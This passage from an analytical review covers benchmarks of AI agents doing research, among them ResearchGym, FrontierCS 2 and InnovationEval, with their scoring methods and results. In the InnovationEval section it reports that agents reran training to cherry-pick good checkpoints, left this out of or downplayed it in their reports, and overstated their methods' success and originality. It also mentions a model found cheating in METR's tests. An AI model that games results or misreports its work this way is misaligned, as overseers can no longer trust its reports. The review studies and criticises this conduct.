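These percentages equal g multiplied by 100, so Opus 4.6's results on AGENT4SCI and NatureBench can be compared. On AGENT4SCI it matched or beat the published method on 18 of 20 benchmarks, and beat it by more than 10% on five. On NatureBench it matched or beat the SOTA on 37% of tasks, and beat it by more than 10% on 12%. The tasks differ, but one would expect a lower rate on NatureBench, because the agents in AGENT4SCI start from the best method, which they can match by changing nothing, and had 24 times as many processor-hours.

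Most of the improvements came from familiar engineering, such as larger models and different training schedules. One agent repeatedly described a standard way of lowering the learning rate as a creative breakthrough. Tuning accounted for only part of the gains. When Zhong and colleagues allowed Opus 4.6 to change only numerical settings, it achieved about half its usual gain on two of six benchmarks and much less on the others.

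The largest gain, 64.4%, was on predicting power flow through an electrical grid. The original model learned to imitate correct solutions. Opus 4.6 also trained it directly to reduce its violations of the physical balance of power, which were what the benchmark measured. In three further runs, Opus 4.6 used this method only once, and its gain in the other two was about 30%.

Zhong and colleagues then gave the agents additional instructions to review the literature, try bold ideas first and check every hour whether they were only adjusting settings. Opus 4.6's average improvement rose to 20.1% and Codex's to 8.1%. The instructions may work less well on other tasks, because Zhong and colleagues wrote them after seeing how agents failed on these.

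Giving agents more time didn't reliably improve their results. In a three-day run on the forest-carbon task, Codex combined the predictions of dozens of models and cut the error on its validation data by 37%. But its error on the hidden test was 25% higher than the published method's, so a researcher who saw only the validation score would have wrongly reported a major advance.

The size of an improvement also depends on how good the published method was. For ten of the 20 benchmarks, the source paper had not tuned its method's settings, which probably left easy gains. ProteinGym, a benchmark for predicting how mutations affect proteins, is a harder test because the agents started from Kermut, the top method on its public leaderboard. The measure is the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects, which is 1 if the predictions put the mutations in exactly the right order. Sonnet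 4.6 raised it from 0.656 to 0.664, or 1.1%, while Codex lowered it to 0.651. The best agent's gain was larger on every other benchmark, and Sonnet's gain here came from a single run. Agents made similarly small gains when they started from a recent record in the NanoGPT speedrun.

A 1% gain is hard to interpret without a human comparison. Zhong and colleagues wanted one but couldn't get specialists for long enough. A protein researcher with the same code, processors and 12 hours might have improved Kermut by much more or not at all.

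## FrontierCS 2: deleting a paper's contribution and asking for a better one

In NatureBench the agent starts with little more than data, and in AGENT4SCI it starts with the best published method. Benchmark builders can also choose a starting point between these two by taking a paper's released code, deleting the new contribution, and asking the agent to replace it with something better. The agent then has working code to build on, and the builders have the original contribution as a reference that runs in the same software.

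Agents' scores depend heavily on how much is deleted. *From Reproduction to Replication* (2025) removed functions from research code and asked agents to get the experiments working again. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 36.5% of the tasks with one function missing and 9.6% of those with two.

### ResearchGym: one win in fifteen runs

Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) built the five tasks in *ResearchGym* from papers that leading AI conferences had singled out in 2025. They kept each paper's datasets, evaluation scripts and earlier methods, removed the new method, and checked that no hint of it remained. They also temporarily put the method back to confirm that it still gave roughly the published scores. The tasks contain 39 sub-tasks, which usually pose the same problem on different datasets, and one sub-task per paper is the main one.

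An agent built on GPT-5 made three attempts at each task, with 12 hours and $10 of model use per attempt. It could search the web, except for pages newer than October 2024 and 160 addresses connected with the papers. It improved on the best earlier method in 1 of 15 runs and produced valid results on 26.5% of the sub-tasks.

In that one run, the agent also beat the published solution on average across two metrics. The task was to identify which moments in a time series led a model to its prediction, and higher is better on both metrics. On the first, the agent scored 0.589 and the published method 0.463. On the second, the agent scored 0.525, below both the published method (0.602) and the earlier method (0.573). Garikaparthi and colleagues divide the agent's score by the published one for each metric, which gives 1.27 and 0.87, and average the two ratios to get 1.07. The agent would not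 have counted as beating the published solution if it had been required to win on both metrics.

Dividing by the published result can also make a failure look like near success. On a task about learning new categories without forgetting old ones, the agent's best accuracy was 80.42%, which is 91% of the published 88.01%. But the earlier method, whose code the agent had, reached 86.75%. The share of the gap between the earlier and published methods that the agent closed is (80.42 − 86.75) ÷ (88.01 − 86.75) = −5.0.

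When the researchers told the agent the core idea of the missing method, it still didn't beat the earlier methods. As in the NanoGPT speedrun, much of the difficulty was in making an idea work. Without the hint, the agents kept having the same idea. On the task about forgetting, more than 20 runs all combined the same two techniques under different names. Garikaparthi and colleagues think the earlier methods in the repository often steered the agents, which could happen in any benchmark that gives agents existing code.

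### MLS-Bench: showing the best methods

*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has 140 tasks in 12 areas of machine learning, each about improving one component, such as an optimizer or a training objective. To reduce the advantage of remembering solutions, the benchmark gives the agent at least three strong human methods, including the best one that the builders could reproduce. An agent that only remembers a known method is therefore unlikely to beat the methods it was given.

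The agent may edit only the code for that component. The builders made the editable part just large enough to hold every established method, and checked that each method still reached its published performance within those limits. They also cap the model's size where necessary, so that an agent can't win by making the model bigger.

A method has to work in at least three settings, and its final score is the geometric mean of its scores in each. If an agent scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.63 but the geometric mean is 0.43. One bad setting therefore lowers the final score a lot, though the method can still earn partial credit.

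Lyu and colleagues found that agents in early 2026 were still far from reliably beating human methods, and that they found tuning easier than inventing a method. FrontierCS 2 also has agents improve one part of a larger system, but it hides the best version of that part and covers much more than machine learning.

### How a FrontierCS 2 task works

*FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a project led from the University of California, Berkeley, contains 48 tasks in 13 areas of computer science, including databases, cryptography, computer architecture and robotics. One task is an original code-breaking challenge, and the other 47 start from code that a paper's authors released. The builders delete the paper's contribution from that code, leave everything it depends on, and keep the deleted part as a private reference.

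One of the papers introduced SVG-EAR, which speeds up video generation. A typical video generator starts with noise and cleans it up over many steps, spending most of its time on attention, in which the model weighs each piece of the video against the others. SVG-EAR groups the pieces into clusters. It computes attention exactly for the pairs of clusters where estimating would cause the most error, and estimates the rest from the clusters' averages.

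The builders deleted the routines that average each cluster, choose which pairs to compute exactly, and do the computation. The rest of the program still calls these functions, and the agent has to write them. To pass, its version must meet four thresholds on every test clip:

| Measure | What it captures | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | Time to generate the clip | At most 0.96 times the authors' |
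| PSNR | Pixel-by-pixel closeness to a video made with full attention | Within 0.25 decibels of the authors' |
| SSIM | Similarity of local structure | Within 0.01 of the authors' |
| LPIPS | Visible difference, as estimated by a neural network | Within 0.005 of the authors' |

Suppose the paper's code takes 700 seconds on a clip and has a PSNR of 20 decibels. The agent's code may take at most 672 seconds. A PSNR of 19.8 would pass, but 19.7 wouldn't. An agent that recreated the paper's code perfectly would fail, because its code must take at least 4% less time.

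The agent has five hours and no internet access, so it can't look up the paper or download the missing code. During the run it can submit patches (sets of changes to the files it may edit), and each task limits it to a set number, between 3 and 100. A separate program, the judge, runs each patch on a set of development workloads and returns a score and the number of workloads that met each threshold. The agent never sees the reference's score or the measurement code.

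The agent names one patch as its final answer, and the judge runs only that patch on the held-out workloads, which include new random seeds, database queries or input graphs, depending on the task. Mang and colleagues leave the choice to the agent, rather than having the judge pick the patch with the best development score, because they regard choosing as part of a researcher's work. That seems right, because agents in the speedrun logs built on many improvements that were only noise, and an agent that makes the same mistake here may submit the wrong patch and fail.

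### A pass on every metric against a single combined score

A run passes only if the final patch meets the threshold for beating the reference on every metric in every held-out workload. The judge also gives each patch a combined score from 0 to 100, which often doesn't match the pass/fail result.

The task called KV Compaction shows how this can happen. A language model that has read an article keeps a large working memory of it, and the agent has to shrink this memory quickly without making the model worse at answering questions. For each article, the combined score is

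score = share of questions answered correctly × (0.75 + 0.25e), where e = 0.5 + log₁₀(r) ÷ 6

Here r is how many times as fast as the authors' code the agent's code runs, and e has to stay between 0 and 1. The bracket equals 0.875 when both run at the same speed (r = 1) and 0.917 when the agent's code is ten times as fast. If the authors' version answers 80% of the questions correctly, an agent's version that is ten times as fast and has a memory of the same size can get the same combined score with 76.4% correct. A user who cares about correct answers may still prefer the authors' version.

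*AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 got the top overall score on a task with 24 test articles, apparently this one, but didn't pass because it failed on two of the articles.

Most of the runs that beat the reference on the combined score missed at least one threshold. Some runs passed with a combined score no higher than the reference's. The thresholds allow small losses in quality, as in the SVG-EAR task, but those losses can lower the combined score.

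A drawback of the strict rule is that the number of metrics and workloads affects how hard a task is, regardless of the science in it. If a patch has a 95% chance of meeting each threshold and there are 20 independent checks, it will pass all of them only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). A pass rate on FrontierCS 2 therefore isn't directly comparable to one on NatureBench.

### The results and the current leaderboard

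Mang and colleagues tested 12 agents, each with one run per task. Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code passed 28 of 48 tasks (58%), and every other agent passed fewer than half. Every agent failed the same 16 tasks. On SVG-EAR, most agents were faster than the paper's method on every clip, but none met all the image thresholds. As in the RSI-Atlas cases, efficiency was easier to achieve than quality.

With one run on each of 48 tasks, the uncertainty is large. If the tasks are a random sample of possible ones, the 95% interval for Opus 5.5's pass rate is about 44% to 71%. The ranking also depends on the budget per run. When it is very small, the cheap model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash comes first, though this depends on how one prices its tokens.

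The leaderboard has since grown to 20 models. On 3 December, Faisal listed Opus 5.5 first with 28 passes, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon with 26 each, Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 24 and GPT-6 Astra with 22. No other model had more than 11. On a second, continuous scale, the top three were within 0.6 points of each other, which is well inside the noise.

Gemini 4 Argon's 26 passes don't fit the original results, in which every agent except Opus 5.5 had fewer than 24. Google's service had refused two of Argon's runs, which counted as failures, but two more passes would not be enough to reach 26. Either Argon has been run again or the evaluation has changed. In any case, a difference of two or three passes is weak evidence of which model is better.

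Mang and colleagues also put agents and tasks on one scale, where a task's difficulty is the strength an agent needs to pass it half the time. The median task's difficulty is about equal to the strongest agent's strength. The scale compares agents only with tasks, and no human expert spent five hours on those tasks, so this result doesn't support Faisal's conclusion that the machines already work at the level of researchers on this kind of task. The original researchers had to find the idea and write the code from a much less promising start, but they had far longer.

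### Two checksums for private lookups

Private information retrieval lets someone read one entry of a server's database without revealing to the server which entry it was. In QuarterPIR, the reader's program (the client) first builds a compact summary of the database. Each lookup then needs only a short request and a short reply.

The agent had to rewrite how the server answers, and could also change the client and the messages. Every lookup had to return the right entry. The agent's version also had to beat the paper's on bytes sent per lookup, every timing and client memory.

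In the paper's version, the server's reply includes one extra value for each group of entries in the database. The client needs only one of these values, to correct a part of its summary that it refreshed after the previous lookup. Asking for that value alone would reveal to the server where the previous lookup went, so the server sends them all and the client ignores the rest.

Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 used the fact that the client already has its own copy of these values and can identify the only two groups where they can differ from the server's. Two checksums are then enough to recover the missing value. Suppose the server's values for five groups are 4, 7, 6, 9 and 5, and the client's are 4, 7, 2, 9 and 3. The client can identify the third and fifth as the only ones that can be wrong.

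The server sends the plain sum, 31, and a second sum in which it multiplies each value by the number of its group, 97. From its own copy, the client gets 25 and 75. If its third value is too low by a and its fifth by b, then

a + b = 31 − 25 = 6

3a + 5b = 97 − 75 = 22

The solution is a = 4 and b = 2, so the true values are 6 and 5. The server sends two numbers regardless of the number of groups, and these numbers don't reveal to it which group the client wanted. RAID-6 disk arrays use the same construction, with arithmetic suited to binary data, to rebuild two failed disks.

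According to Faisal, this made each lookup 27% smaller. Most of the other agents also passed the task, but none achieved nearly as large a reduction. GPT-6.1 Sol got a slightly higher combined score with a far smaller reduction. Mang and colleagues found the checksums only because they read the patches.

### Two ways to speed up a packet scheduler

A network switch has to decide millions of times per second which waiting packet to send next. BBQ does this with a circuit on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure for a particular job. The circuit uses a tree of bits to mark which priorities have packets waiting. Each bit has a counter for the packets below it, so the circuit can clear the bit when the last one leaves.

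The agent had to rewrite the logic of the tree's levels. Its circuit had to work correctly and beat the paper's circuit on throughput and worst-case delay at every tree size, including one larger than any the agent saw during development.

A circuit's clock can run only as fast as its slowest step allows. On the smaller trees, the slowest step in the paper's design starts by reading a counter from on-chip memory. The previous operation may have changed that counter, so the circuit has to compare the value it read with recent updates before using it.

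Gemini 4 Argon kept the counters in memory but had the circuit work out the comparison while the read was still under way, so little remained to do when the value arrived. Claude Opus 5.5 moved all the counters out of memory into registers, which the circuit can use immediately, and updated a whole level of the tree in one clock cycle. No operation on the development trees then had to wait for a read.

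Only Opus 5.5, Argon and GPT-6.1 Sol passed. Opus 5.5's circuit was the fastest on the largest tree tested (4,096 priorities), but it also used the most logic of the three there. It doesn't support trees as large as BBQ was designed for. Argon's circuit was about the same size as BBQ's and kept BBQ's memory layout. The combined score puts Opus 5.5 first because it counts speed but not size, but an engineer with a crowded chip or a very large tree would probably choose Argon's circuit.

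Moving the counters into registers wasn't enough on its own, because other agents did the same and their code was still slower than the authors' code on the largest tree.

### What the pass rate misses about invention

The checksums are the best evidence here that an agent can contribute an idea and not just faster code. The construction is old, but the agent saw that a problem about privacy had the same structure as one about broken disks. METR classified many similar steps in the human speedrun records as adaptations of existing ideas. Nobody has shown that the idea was new to private information retrieval, and it would score low on a measure of novelty that counts changed components. Still, it goes well beyond the tuning behind many of the gains on other benchmarks, though it is scored as one pass, the same as a patch that saves a few bytes.

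An agent can also have a good idea and gain nothing from it. On SVG-EAR, GPT-6 Astra kept the paper's design but changed how it decides how much to compute. SVG-EAR predicts how large the errors in its estimates will be, whereas Astra's code measures them every few steps by computing exact attention for a small sample. It then gives each part of the model the smallest budget that keeps the error under a limit. Astra also corrected a bias that the paper had left in the estimates.

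Its videos were generated faster than SVG-EAR's on every clip and were, on average, closer to those made with full attention. The run failed because image quality was outside the thresholds on two clips. That may be the right verdict for a user with strict quality requirements, but anyone working on SVG-EAR would presumably want to know about the bias.

It is hard to say how common such ideas are. The 12 agents made 576 runs, but Mang and colleagues describe only three tasks in detail, presumably because something interesting happened on them. The other passes could contain more inventions like the checksums, or mostly careful engineering. To find out, someone would have to read the patches, ideally without knowing which ones had passed.

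An agent doesn't have to rebuild the original method, and Muse Wonder 1.0 replaced an important part of one. Faisal's claim that the agents rebuild known contributions and don't invent new ones is therefore too strong, but it fairly describes where the agent's work begins.

### The shape of the hole, old code and memory

The program still calls the deleted functions by name. If the builders had made a task from the birdsong paper and left in a call to a function named "add_rain", they would have given away the idea. SVG-EAR's remaining code reveals less, but still a lot. The agent can learn from it that somebody thought this step of the computation worth changing, what information goes in, and what has to come out.

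The original researchers had to discover all of this, and it may have been the hardest part of their work. ResearchGym tried to remove such hints, but the earlier methods' code still seems to have influenced what the agents tried. FrontierCS 2 also lets an agent edit only the files that held the contribution, so an agent that saw a better place to make changes couldn't make them there.

The reference may also be easy to beat. Researchers often release code to support a paper and stop optimising once the result is good enough to publish. Some tasks come from older work, such as a 2008 paper on software testing and a 2017 program for comparing DNA sequences, and hardware and programming techniques have improved since then.

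This objection is weaker where the paper's only goal was speed, as in several of the database tasks, or where the code comes from a competition, as with a branch predictor from a 2025 championship. A table of pass rates by the age and purpose of the reference would show how much the objection matters.

Finally, almost all the deleted code was public, so a model may have trained on it, and cutting off internet access doesn't prevent that. The thresholds help somewhat, since an agent that had memorized the original SVG-EAR code would still have to make it 4% faster. But it would have nearly the full five hours to do so, while an agent whose model hadn't trained on the code would spend much of that time getting something to work. For the older papers, the model may also have trained on later work that improved on them.

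Mang and colleagues are keeping more than 100 other tasks private, which stops developers from training on them. But if those tasks also come from published work, a model may still have been trained on the papers behind them. One could check for this by comparing pass rates on code from before and after each model's knowledge cutoff, but very few of the 48 tasks would fall after the cutoff of a model released this autumn.

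## InnovationEval: inventing a training method the model had never seen

Agents in FrontierCS 2 had probably trained on much of the code they were trying to beat. InnovationEval, an experiment by Epoch AI, avoids this by using a paper that came out after the knowledge cutoffs of the two main models tested. Each agent had to invent a way of training language models that improved on a strong existing one (Owen and Bye, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, 2026). The hidden reference was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which human researchers published in January 2026. The agents could use a completely different method, as long as it brought a similar gain.

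The better of the two agents achieved 15% of SDPO's gain. Both agents overstated the success and originality of their work in their reports.

### Learning from an error message

SDPO is a method of post-training, the training a language model gets after it has learned to predict text. Developers often use reinforcement learning for post-training, in which the model attempts a problem, gets a reward, and becomes more likely to produce answers like those that earned high rewards.

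A widely used version is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model answers each question several times and the training program compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Suppose the model writes eight programs for a coding problem, and two pass their tests and get a reward of 1 while the rest get 0. The average is 0.25. GRPO then raises the probability of every token in the passing programs with a weight of 0.75 (1 − 0.25), and lowers the probability of every token in the failing ones with a weight of 0.25. It treats all lines of a failing program alike, even though only one may be bad. If all eight programs fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing.

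A failed program usually comes with more information than a zero, such as an error message that says where it divided by zero. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, found a way to use it. The model gets the question again, this time with the feedback on its first answer and, if another of its attempts worked, a correct solution. It doesn't write a new answer. The training program only checks how likely the model now considers each token of the old one:

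weight of a token = ln(probability with feedback ÷ probability without feedback)

If the model gave a faulty token a probability of 0.6 at first and 0.15 after seeing the error message, the token's weight is ln(0.15 ÷ 0.6) = −1.39. A token whose probability stays the same gets a weight of ln 1 = 0. Training then moves the probabilities the model gives without feedback towards those it gave with feedback. This lets the model learn from a question even when all its attempts fail.

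Hübotter and colleagues compared SDPO with an improved version of GRPO on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. A small open-weight model, Qwen3-8B, solved 48.8% of them after SDPO training and 41.2% after GRPO. SDPO needed a quarter as many practice answers to reach GRPO's final accuracy. Each SDPO training step takes only slightly longer than a GRPO step because the model doesn't have to write a second answer.

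### What 3,000 GPU-hours allow

The two agents were built on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model of July 2026, and Anthropic's Fable 5. Each began with a strong existing method, probably the improved GRPO or something close to it, and had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments, enough to run eight GPUs for more than two weeks. In the SDPO paper's experiments on science questions, a training run took about six hours on four GPUs, or 24 GPU-hours. On similar hardware, 3,000 GPU-hours would be enough for about 125 such runs.

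The agents had no internet access, so they couldn't look up SDPO or anything that came after it. They had to think of an idea, write the code, run the experiments, interpret the results and decide when to stop. This tested more of the research process than most of the benchmarks so far, although the agents still didn't have to choose the problem or the measure of success.

### How 35% became 15%

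Only Sol, of the two, improved on the baseline. Judged generously, its method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times, the part of the method that followed the task's rules achieved only 15% of SDPO's gain.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the baseline reaches 40% accuracy after ten hours of training and SDPO reaches 48%. After the same number of steps, the agent's method reaches 42.8%, which closes (42.8 − 40) ÷ (48 − 40) = 35% of the gap. But those steps took more than ten hours, and at ten hours the agent's method had only reached 41.2%, or 15% of the gap.

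Counting time this way is fair because any method may look better if it trains for longer. In the SDPO paper's chemistry test, GRPO raised Qwen3-8B to 65.9% after one hour and 74.5% after five. The four extra hours added 8.6 points, more than SDPO's 6.4-point lead over GRPO at the end. If a new method takes twice as long per step, comparing methods at equal steps gives it twice the computing time and makes any gain from that extra time look like a gain from the idea.

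Sol seems to have got the remaining 15% by copying earlier methods, so that part was not much of an invention either. Contrary to Fable 5's report, its technique brought no improvement.

### Keeping the best of several runs

When they struggled to make progress, both agents repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the good results. This can make random variation look like improvement, as in the NanoGPT speedrun, where agents' logs recorded many gains that weren't real.

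Suppose an agent adds a useless component to a method whose true average accuracy is 60%. It trains the modified method five times and gets 59.1%, 60.4%, 61.2%, 59.0% and 60.3%. The average is still 60%, but the agent reports its best run, 61.2%. If the reference method scores 64%, the useless component appears to have closed 1.2 ÷ 4 = 30% of the gap.

The error grows with more runs. If results vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, an agent could expect to appear to close nearly 40% of this gap by running the baseline ten times and keeping the best score.

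InnovationEval tests whether a new method trains better models than the old one. To compare them fairly, researchers need to run both the same number of times and compare the averages, because the old method would also look better if they kept only the best of five runs. A company that only wants one good model could reasonably train it five times and use the best version.

The transcripts show that both agents recognised that the reruns would falsely raise their scores. Fable 5 described the reruns in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of the model saved during training). It mentioned them only in passing in its final report, and only for some of the measurements. Sol didn't mention them in its report. Owen and Bye excluded the resulting gains, but they aren't sure how much of the behaviour was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion or incoherence.

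In their reports, the agents also described the new mechanisms in detail without saying how little effect they had, and barely acknowledged the existing work they were based on. Little of this was strictly false, but someone who read only the report would have believed that the agent had found something. In some ways this is worse than an obvious error, because it takes an expert with access to the logs to find the problem.

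METR (2026) had already found Sol cheating when it tested the model in June. METR had to discard those attempts, which left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. It estimated the length of task that Sol could handle at 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

Evaluators can prevent most of the damage from noise by rerunning the final submission themselves. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a competition to train an image recogniser quickly, in which each solution is scored by running it 200 times. Averaging those runs reduces the random error to about 7% of the error in a single run. This works when training is short, but at 24 GPU-hours per run, 200 repetitions would take 4,800 GPU-hours, more than an InnovationEval agent's entire budget. A few fresh runs of each method would still be practical, and would be enough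 to expose a gain that came entirely from picking the best result.

### Models that had read the answer

After the task was built but before the write-up, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic released Fable 5.1. The models' training data probably included the SDPO paper, and both showed signs of remembering its details. This would spoil most benchmarks, but Owen and Bye used it to test whether an agent can carry out the idea when it doesn't have to think of it.

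Astra got the highest score in the experiment, with a method derived from a partial reimplementation of SDPO. It never wrote that its work was based on an existing method, but it searched the starting code for the string "SDPO". Owen and Bye therefore attribute most of its score to memory. Astra's lead over Sol may not mean that OpenAI's models became much better at inventing training methods in a few months, because Astra, the newer model, may just have reused a method it had memorized.

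Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO too, but gave up after several experiments went badly. It then presented another change as its main contribution, although that change added little to its score.

In a separate test, Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, and it still fell short of SDPO's published result. This is the cleanest comparison of the three because the same model had failed without the paper. At least some of the difficulty must therefore lie in carrying out the idea rather than coming up with it. Agents in ResearchGym also failed to beat earlier methods after researchers told them the core of the missing method.

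Small details can decide whether a method of this kind works. Hübotter and colleagues made SDPO's training much more stable by letting the "teacher" version of the model change more slowly than the version being trained, and by using a different measure of the distance between the two versions' probabilities. An agent that remembers the main idea but not these details could get poor results and conclude that the idea is bad. We don't know whether this happened to Fable 5.1. But a failed experiment alone doesn't show whether the idea or the code was at fault, and an agent testing its own idea has no published result as evidence that another week of debugging is worthwhile.

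Ideas still matter. Sol and Fable 5 had thousands of GPU-hours to find a good one and didn't. The tests with the paper show only that good ideas would not have been enough.

The tests also assume that SDPO achieves its published gain in Epoch AI's setup. In RSI-Atlas, a reproduced pruning method kept only about 6% of its published improvement, so the assumption needs checking. The SDPO researchers have released their code, which makes this fairly easy.

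### One paper as the yardstick

InnovationEval's main weakness is that it rests on a single paper. SDPO might be an unusually hard idea to find, or an unusually easy one. Some evidence suggests that anyone who knew the literature of late 2025 could have found it. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, published in February 2026, proposes a very similar method, in which a version of the model that has seen a critique of its answer teaches the version that hasn't.

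That makes the agents' failure look worse, but the comparison also favours the humans, because the evaluators picked SDPO after it had succeeded. Many people work on post-training, and most of their ideas presumably don't beat a strong baseline, so the evaluators are to some extent comparing an ordinary agent run with the best of many human attempts. Nobody knows how often a capable human team with the same 3,000 GPU-hours would have matched SDPO.

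The size of the reference gain also depends on the model and task. Hübotter and colleagues trained two models on four sciences and tool use, which gives ten comparisons. After five hours, SDPO was ahead of the improved GRPO in seven of them and behind in three. On biology questions, for example, Qwen3-8B reached 56.8% with SDPO and 59.9% with GRPO, so an agent that submitted the baseline unchanged would have beaten the reference.

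SDPO can also be improved on. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (June 2026) proves that training methods of this family can settle on a model that is strictly worse than the best available one, and proposes a replacement called DistIL. An agent that had found something like DistIL could have scored above 100%. SDPO is still a reasonable standard for testing whether agents can make one good advance in a fast-moving field.

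A bigger problem is that Sol's 15% and Fable 5's zero come from very few attempts at one task, so they are weak evidence that Sol is the better researcher. They are stronger evidence that neither model could do the task reliably, because both failed in similar ways and the models that knew the answer failed too. Owen and Bye call the results early and plan to add more papers. They think recent models score far better than those of a year ago would have.

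The builders will need to find new papers quickly. SDPO appeared in January 2026, and by early October the newest models had apparently been trained on it. The builders have to find a suitable paper, turn it into a task and run it before new models have been trained on that paper. If developers train on more recent data, there will be fewer papers to choose from. Each generation of models also needs a new paper, so the builders can't easily tell whether a higher score comes from a better agent or an easier paper. They could run older models on the new paper too, but each run takes 3,000 GPU-hours, so this soon gets expensive.

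One way around the deadline is to use unpublished work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents did all the engineering for two such projects but made little progress on the research questions.

### Why AI companies report much better results

In November, a month after Owen and Bye concluded that AI is far from automating AI research, OpenAI published figures that give a very different impression. Its agents completed an estimated 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers may account for part of the improvement by getting better at choosing what to delegate.

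The averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved complex code for running finished models.

These figures are compatible with InnovationEval's results because they come from much smaller tasks, which a person chose. A research project consists of many such tasks, and someone has to notice when one goes wrong. If a project needed five tasks in a row, each with an independent 46% chance of success, an agent that never corrected a failure would complete the project 2% of the time (0.46⁵). The same agent could be extremely useful with a researcher checking each result and sending it back when necessary, but Sol and Fable 5 had nobody to tell them that their gains were noise.

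In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), from the same month, participants had eight hours of their own working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster, with help from either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. So Fable 5 made people considerably more productive than Opus 4.6 did, even though it had failed to invent a training method by itself. The task was also easier, since running time is simple to measure and many known tricks can reduce it. Because both groups used AI, this small pilot doesn't show how fast people would have worked without it.

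METR also estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't see most of the key evidence, but even if the figure is right, it measures progress at a company where human researchers use AI. Progress could double because agents write code and run experiments faster, while people still supply most of the ideas. Anthropic's own estimate that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August is also for work done under human supervision.

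In a more direct test of judgment, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) reports the result that is hardest to reconcile with InnovationEval. It tests experimental skill by giving a model a fixed research problem and letting it design experiments, which a separate coding agent runs. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert's score with 2.3 times less compute (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). If models are already better than experts at designing experiments, one might expect them to do better on InnovationEval.

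But TasteVal separates designing experiments from coding them, while the attempts to implement SDPO suggest that agents have trouble combining the two. TasteVal also allows only 40 GPU-hours per run, and its main measure rewards reaching a given score efficiently. An agent can match an expert's score very efficiently without being able to go much beyond it. The best models' efficiency on TasteVal has doubled every three months since December 2025, but the doubling time for their final scores is more than 14 months.

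OpenAI's researchers describe a similar division of labour, though it may be changing. In interviews for the company's November report, they complained about agents' research judgment and credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. For the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex had helped to generate key insights about pretraining. Those insights came from work with experienced researchers, so they don't contradict the results Sol and Fable 5 got working alone. But they suggest that results from models released in the summer may already understate what the best agents can contribute.

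## Questions with no published answer: unpublished papers, open problems and mathematical records

The paper behind InnovationEval stopped being a fair test once newer models had trained on it. Questions with no published answer avoid this problem, but someone has to judge the agents' answers on their merits.

Conference reviewers judge new papers, and they have accepted a few written by AI. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* argues that acceptance is weak evidence of a paper's quality. When the NeurIPS conference gave the same submissions to two committees, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Developers can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the one that was accepted. For some questions, there are better ways to judge an answer, such as asking researchers who have already spent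 months on the same problem or, in mathematics, having a computer check every step.

### Six days on an unpublished paper

In a shadow evaluation, an agent works on the central question of a finished paper that is not yet public. The paper's authors then grade the agent's paper as if reviewing it for a conference. A group led from Princeton University tried this in the summer of 2026 with two NeurIPS submissions. One is about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other is about detecting when TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, is given a different kind of data than before, which can make its predictions unreliable.

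The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 in a harness called OpenClaw. For each question it had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented graphics processors and full access to the web.

The agent completed all the engineering. It reviewed the literature, fixed faults in its rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only for practical matters, such as a bug in the harness, a one-day extension and a request to make the papers more readable. Nine of the 11 study collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

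Both papers were still clear rejections. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper got a 2 and the TabPFN paper got a 1. The experts thought the agents' opening hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but the agents went wrong after their first experiments failed. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours, after small experiments that mostly used artificial changes to the data. It spent the remaining days defending the conclusion that no detector of this type could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this generalization from small experiments a "proof by example" fallacy.

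The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. It compared traits it had picked by hand. David Africa, who graded its paper, described the experiments as "bizarre, and hard to understand". Both agents left more than half their model budget unspent. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

Each agent could call on a reviewer, a separate copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. In about 15 rounds, this reviewer never recommended acceptance. It found many of the faults that the experts later found, including the hand-picked traits, but it listed them among minor complaints and mostly gave a "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims, but never started again with a different approach. They also gave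 too much weight to the most lenient of three outside reviewing tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

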